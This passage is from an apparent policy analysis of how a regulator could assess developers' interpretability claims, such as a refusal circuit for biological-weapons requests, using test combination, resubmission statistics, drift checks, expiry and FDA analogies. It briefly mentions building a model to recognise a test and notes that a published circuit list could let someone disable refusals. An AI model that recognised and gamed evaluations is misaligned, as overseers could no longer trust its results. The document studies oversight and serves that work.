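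Heavy penalties can also discourage honesty. If a low score or a failed replication brought a fine, developers would file as little as possible and stop publishing results that might count against them. The regulator should therefore penalise concealment, such as hiding analyses, altering data or building a model to recognise the test. It should not fine developers for honest mistakes that they report and correct, though the filing would still fail.

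A penalty deters cheating only in proportion to the chance of detection. Suppose failing the test would delay a release by a month and cost a developer $50 million, and the developer expects a 5% chance of being caught if it cheats. In purely financial terms, cheating pays unless the penalty exceeds $1 billion. If unannounced tests and independent replication raised the chance of detection to 25%, that threshold would fall to $200 million.

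## Combining the tests into a verdict

Each test described so far gives the regulator a separate result, and the results can conflict. The hypothetical filing about biological weapons shows how a regulator could combine them into one decision. All figures in this example, including the requirements, are invented.

The developer claims that circuit C, a list of 400 connections mostly in the model's late layers, makes the model decline requests for practical help with biological weapons. The filing belongs at Level 3 of the ladder proposed earlier, because separate classifiers also block such requests. The developer froze the weights and the circuit, and registered its analysis. The assessor then drew 59 types of request at random from its own list and ran five tests.

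| Test | Requirement | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | C scores between 0.80 and 1.20 on all 59 types of request | 0.86 to 1.07 | Pass |
| Necessity | Ablating C cuts the refusal rate by at least 80 percentage points | 88 points | Pass |
| Comparison with chance | C beats at least 96 of 100 random circuits | 100 of 100 | Pass |
| Replication | Two assessors' average scores differ by no more than 0.06 | 0.95 and 0.93 | Pass |
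| Agreement between settings | At least 80% of specifications support the claim | 72% | Fail |

The first four results are good. With 400 prompts for each type of request, the lowest score, 0.86, has a 90% confidence interval of about 0.84 to 0.88, which lies inside the window. With 59 passing scores, the regulator can also be 95% confident that C would pass on at least 95% of the types on the list.

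The failure is in the modal share. A panel had approved 100 specifications before anyone saw the results. In 72 of them, the search found a late-layer circuit that shared at least half its connections with C. In another 14, it found a late-layer circuit with little in common with C, and in the last 14 it found a middle-layer circuit.

The assessor ran every specification on the list, so the 72% has no sampling error that more data would reduce. The developer might argue that 72% is close to 80% and that a second run could score higher, but only changing the list could raise the result substantially.

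This kind of disagreement is plausible for real refusal circuits. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes several independent searches on the same version of Llama-3-8B. Each circuit found could produce refusals alone, but the average overlap between circuits was only 0.26. But the search rewarded circuits for refusing and did not require them to match the model. One circuit refused every harmful test prompt, while the model refused 48%. That circuit would probably fail a faithfulness window. Circuits that match the model more closely might overlap more.

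### What the regulator can decide

The regulator has three options, which differ in what the developer may do afterwards.

| Decision | The developer may | The developer may not |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the filing | Keep the model in use where the licence rests on other evidence, and file again | Cite the explanation in support of any decision |
| Accept a coarser claim | State that the refusals arise mostly in the late layers, and monitor activity there | Rely on the list of connections, for instance by arguing that an update is harmless because it leaves C alone |
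| Accept with conditions | Rely on C for six months, while the classifiers stay on and the weights stay private | Keep relying on C after that if the modal share is still below 80% |

Of the 100 specifications, 86 support the coarser claim that the refusals arise mostly in the late layers, so it passes. The other four results also support it because C is mostly in the late layers. A developer can't always get a filing to pass by making its claim coarser. When Mahale reduced the possible statements for overseers from nine to three, the modal share rose only from 41.1% to 47.9%, and even the two-statement version for people affected by a decision was below 80%.

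The developer should have to register its fallback claim before the tests. Otherwise it could wait for the results and claim that the refusals arise "in the middle or late layers", which all 100 specifications support but which gives the regulator very little information. A registered fallback doesn't give the developer an extra chance to pass a wrong claim. Every specification that supports the narrow claim also supports the broad one, so if the broad claim is wrong, the developer can get a claim accepted only if the broad claim passes its own test.

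In this case the regulator should accept the coarser claim and reject C. Conditional acceptance makes sense when the missing evidence is likely to become available with time, for example if all 28 conflicting specifications used one ablation method that researchers were already investigating. Here, half of them produced a different circuit in the same layers, which suggests that C is one of several circuits that can perform the task, and waiting six months would not change that.

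The same results should lead to outright rejection if the developer wanted to resume a halted training run after repairing the model by removing a particular circuit. Knowing only which layers the fault was in would not rule out a second circuit that does the same thing.

### Why every test has to pass

Requiring a pass on every test is hard on good filings. Call a filing sound if its explanation is right. If a sound filing passes each of five independent tests 95% of the time, it passes all five with probability

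0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

so the regulator rejects 23% of sound filings. If the same filings tend to do well on every test, the joint pass rate is somewhere between 77% and 95%.

The same arithmetic applies to drug trials. FDA's guidance on trials that measure several outcomes gives the example of migraine drugs, which may have to relieve both the headache and the patient's most bothersome other symptom. If a trial has an 80% chance of success on each of two independent outcomes, it has a 64% chance of success on both. FDA recommends a larger trial, with about a 90% chance of success on each. It calls the alternative of relaxing the significance level for each outcome "not acceptable", because success on each outcome would then be weaker evidence.

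An AI regulator could likewise ask for larger samples without changing the cutoffs. For 95% of sound filings to pass overall, each of the five tests would have to pass 99% of them. Using more prompts can reach that rate for the faithfulness scores but would do little for the modal share, which depends mostly on the settings.

The five tests also protect the regulator less than simple multiplication suggests. If an unsound filing had an independent 5% chance of passing each test, it would pass all five about once in 3 million attempts. But an unsound filing may have only one serious flaw. For example, a circuit that fits only the developer's prompts could do well on every test that doesn't use new prompts. It is safer to assume that only one test will detect the flaw, which leaves a 5% chance of false acceptance.

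Averaging the test scores would let strong results make up for weak ones, which some developers would prefer. Suppose the regulator marked each of five tests from 0 to 1 and required an average of 0.80. A filing that scored 0.95 on four tests would pass with 0.20 on the fifth, even if only the fifth could detect its flaw.

FDA warns against the same mistake in its guidance on drug samples that fail a quality test. Suppose a drug must contain 90% to 110% of the stated dose. A first result of 89% and retests of 90% and 91% average 90%, which is within the limits, but the retests tend to confirm that the dose is low. Results of 80%, 85% and 105% also average 90%, but their spread suggests that the measurements may be unreliable. In both cases, FDA wants manufacturers to judge the batch by the individual results. It allows them to average repeated measurements of one uniform sample if the test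 method specifies this beforehand. By the same reasoning, an assessor can average results across prompts within one type of request but shouldn't average sufficiency with modal share.

Accepting a filing that passes any one of the tests would be even worse. The FDA calculates that a drug that does nothing would have about a 22% chance of appearing to work if it had to succeed on only one of ten independent outcomes, compared with 2.5% if there were a single outcome.

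### Resubmission

A developer whose filing fails will want to try again. If an unsound filing has a 5% chance of passing each time and the attempts are independent, the chance that it passes at least once in five attempts is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

Some drug manufacturers once exploited this openly by testing a batch repeatedly until one sample passed, then releasing the batch. BioPharm International, a trade magazine, calls this the most significant abuse of statistical methods in the industry and says it became a major problem after a 1993 lawsuit between the US government and Barr Laboratories. The FDA calls it "testing into compliance" and expects manufacturers to fix the maximum number of retests in advance and report every result. If an investigation finds no laboratory error, the manufacturer has no scientific basis for discarding the failed result in favour of a later pass.

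Banning resubmission would be too harsh, because the regulator rejects 23% of sound filings by chance. Allowing one further attempt raises the share of sound filings that eventually pass from 77% to about 95%, and the share of unsound ones from 5% to about 10%. If the regulator wants to keep the share for unsound filings at 5%, it can tighten the tests so that an unsound filing has only a 2.5% chance of passing on each attempt.

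The developer should also have to say what has changed since the first attempt. If the circuits varied because each search used a different sample of prompts, the developer could file a certified circuit of the kind Anani and colleagues developed. If nothing has changed, the second filing only repeats the first with a new sample of prompts, and the regulator should judge the two together.

### How many accepted filings are sound

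The regulator also needs to know how far it can trust the filings it accepts. This depends on how many of the filings it receives are sound. If 30% are sound, sound filings pass 77% of the time and unsound ones pass 5% of the time, the share of accepted filings that are sound is

0.30 × 0.77 / (0.30 × 0.77 + 0.70 × 0.05) ≈ 0.87

The share falls quickly when sound filings are rare or developers can keep trying.

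| Filings received that are sound | One attempt | Up to two attempts | Up to five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 91% | 82% |
| 30% | 87% | 81% | 65% |
| 10% | 63% | 52% | 33% |
| 5% | 45% | 34% | 19% |

If only 5% of filings are sound, most accepted filings are wrong even when each developer gets one attempt. A 5% share is plausible for the first years of such a scheme, given that all four published circuits in Shi and colleagues' study failed the equivalence test. If 10% of filings are sound, the regulator would have to cut the false acceptance rate from 5% to about 1.3% for 87% of accepted filings to be sound again.

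Nobody will know the true share at the start, but the regulator can estimate it from its own records. Planted filings show how often assessors pass sound and unsound explanations. If the rates are 77% and 5%, and assessors pass 20 of the first 100 real filings, then about 21% of the filings were sound, because

0.21 × 0.77 + 0.79 × 0.05 ≈ 0.20

About 80% of the accepted filings would then be sound. With only 100 filings, the estimate is rough, and the true share could easily be anywhere from 10% to 32%. The regulator could still use the estimate to decide whether to demand more evidence the following year.

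### Changes that end an acceptance

An acceptance covers only the weights the assessor tested. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked circuits in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B during fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). The circuits changed considerably, even for a task on which the model was already more than 85% accurate. Connections involving attention changed more than those involving MLPs. An explanation consisting mainly of attention heads may therefore go out of date sooner than one about stored facts.

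Yu and colleagues found similar drift in refusal circuits during safety training. They started each search from the circuit found in the previous version of the model. Circuits from neighbouring versions had an overlap of 0.78 to 0.98, but the overlap between the original circuit and later ones fell to about 0.60. Some of this drift may be noise in the search, since independent searches of identical weights found circuits that overlapped much less.

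Training on harmless material can also affect safety behavior. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes a safety-trained model after fine-tuning on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The model still had its internal signal for refusing, but a stronger signal for complying now overrode it. The change was mainly in the last layers, which the accepted claim is about. A developer's assurance that an update was unrelated to safety would therefore not be enough to keep an acceptance valid.

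Requiring a full new filing for every update would be impractical. FDA avoids this for medical devices that contain AI by letting the manufacturer submit a plan for future changes with its original application. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, assess their effects, and explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them. If FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

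Under the version FDA issued in December 2024, a manufacturer's plan has to include acceptance criteria fixed in advance. A significant change that the plan doesn't cover, or that doesn't meet the criteria, probably needs a new application before release. Selling a device that departs from its plan would generally be illegal, and FDA can respond with seizure or an injunction.

A similar arrangement for the biological weapons filing might look like this.

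| Change | Effect on the acceptance |
|---|---|
| New interface or price | None |
| Further training that the registered plan covers | Continues if the new weights pass the tests fixed in the plan |
| Any other further training | Lapses until the regulator accepts a new filing |
| New system prompt or tools | Lapses, because the claim names the context |
| Classifiers switched off, or weights published | Ends, and a new filing must meet Level 4 |

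Developers could automate much of the retesting. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a software library that scores a fine-tuned model's safety, locates its refusal circuits again and rescores any repaired version before release. The regulator would still need an assessor to check some updates with prompts the developer hasn't seen.

Many small updates can add up to a large change even if each one passes a comparison with the version before it. US law guards against a related problem in medical devices. A manufacturer can seek clearance for a new device by showing that it is equivalent to an older one. If the older device has been changed under a change plan, the comparison must use the version that FDA originally authorised. An AI regulator could similarly require developers to compare each update with the weights that the assessor tested.

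Frequent retesting also produces false alarms. If a sound explanation passes each retest 95% of the time, it has only a 54% chance of passing all twelve retests in a year of monthly updates. Each retest therefore needs a sample large enough to pass sound explanations more than 95% of the time. When an explanation fails a retest, the developer could keep the previous version of the model in use while the assessor investigates.

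### Expiry

An acceptance should expire even if the model's weights haven't changed, because users may start making different kinds of requests or researchers may discover that an ablation method is unreliable.

Under the EU's AI Act, the certificates that notified bodies issue for high-risk systems last up to five years for Annex I systems and up to four years for Annex III systems (European Commission, *Article 44*). The provider can ask for an extension, which must be based on a re-assessment (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 44*). A notified body can suspend, withdraw or restrict a certificate if the system stops meeting the requirements and the provider doesn't correct the problem.

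Twelve months would be a more sensible limit than four years for accepting evidence about a circuit. Anthropic alone released several new models in 2026, and interpretability methods are changing nearly as fast. The acceptance would end earlier if researchers discredited a method it depends on. If the model's weights have not changed at renewal, the assessor could test the same circuit on new prompts, which takes far less work than a new search.

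### Publishing failures and hearing appeals

If the regulator publishes only the filings it accepts, outsiders can't tell how many attempts a developer made or which methods tend to fail. Developers are unlikely to volunteer this. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical publisher, cites a 2015 FDA analysis that found drug companies left 85% of the agency's concerns about safety and effectiveness out of their public statements, and didn't mention demands for new trials 40% of the time.

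In 2025 the FDA began publishing its rejection letters promptly after sending them. It names the company but removes trade secrets and personal information. A lawyer quoted by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory professionals, is concerned that publishing them may violate the agency's own disclosure rules. An AI regulator could avoid that dispute if the law explicitly gave it the power to publish.

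For the biological weapons filing, the regulator would publish the claim, the five results and the reasons for the decision. It would withhold the list of connections, since anyone who obtained the weights could use the list to disable the refusals.

A developer should be able to appeal if the assessor tested the wrong weights, made a coding error or ignored the registered plan. FDA's rules for failed drug samples are a useful model. When an investigation finds a clear laboratory error, the retest result replaces the original, which stays on record with an explanation. FDA says it is often important for a second analyst, at least as experienced as the first, to do at least some of the retesting.

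An appeal should not give the developer new prompts unless the panel finds an error, because new prompts would otherwise make the appeal a resubmission. Outsiders should also have a right of appeal, because a developer has no reason to challenge the false acceptance of its own filing.

### Revising a cutoff

The developer in the example could argue, perhaps correctly, that the 80% requirement is arbitrary and that 70% would be just as reasonable. But if the regulator lowered the requirement to let this filing pass, the next developer, with a modal share of 65%, would expect the same treatment.

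FDA says that clinical researchers should not change the analysis plan after they have learned which patients received the drug and have run the statistical tests. Mahale followed a similar rule when the usual way of calculating margins of error did not work for some results. It reported those results without margins, because choosing a new method after seeing the numbers would have been an example of the problem under study.

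A regulator has to change its cutoffs occasionally, since the first ones will rest on little experience. It could review them on a fixed date each year, using results from planted filings and any new evidence about harm. Before adopting a new cutoff, it would publish how many past decisions the change would have reversed, so everyone could see which companies stood to gain. The new cutoff would apply only to filings registered after that date, and existing acceptances would remain valid until they expired.

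If researchers showed that an ablation method often favours wrong circuits, the regulator should be able to suspend acceptances that relied on it immediately, rather than leave them in force until the annual review. Lowering a requirement is rarely as urgent and can wait for the review. If the next review reduced the required modal share to 70%, the developer could refile its claim about C, but the assessor would use new prompts and count it as a second attempt.
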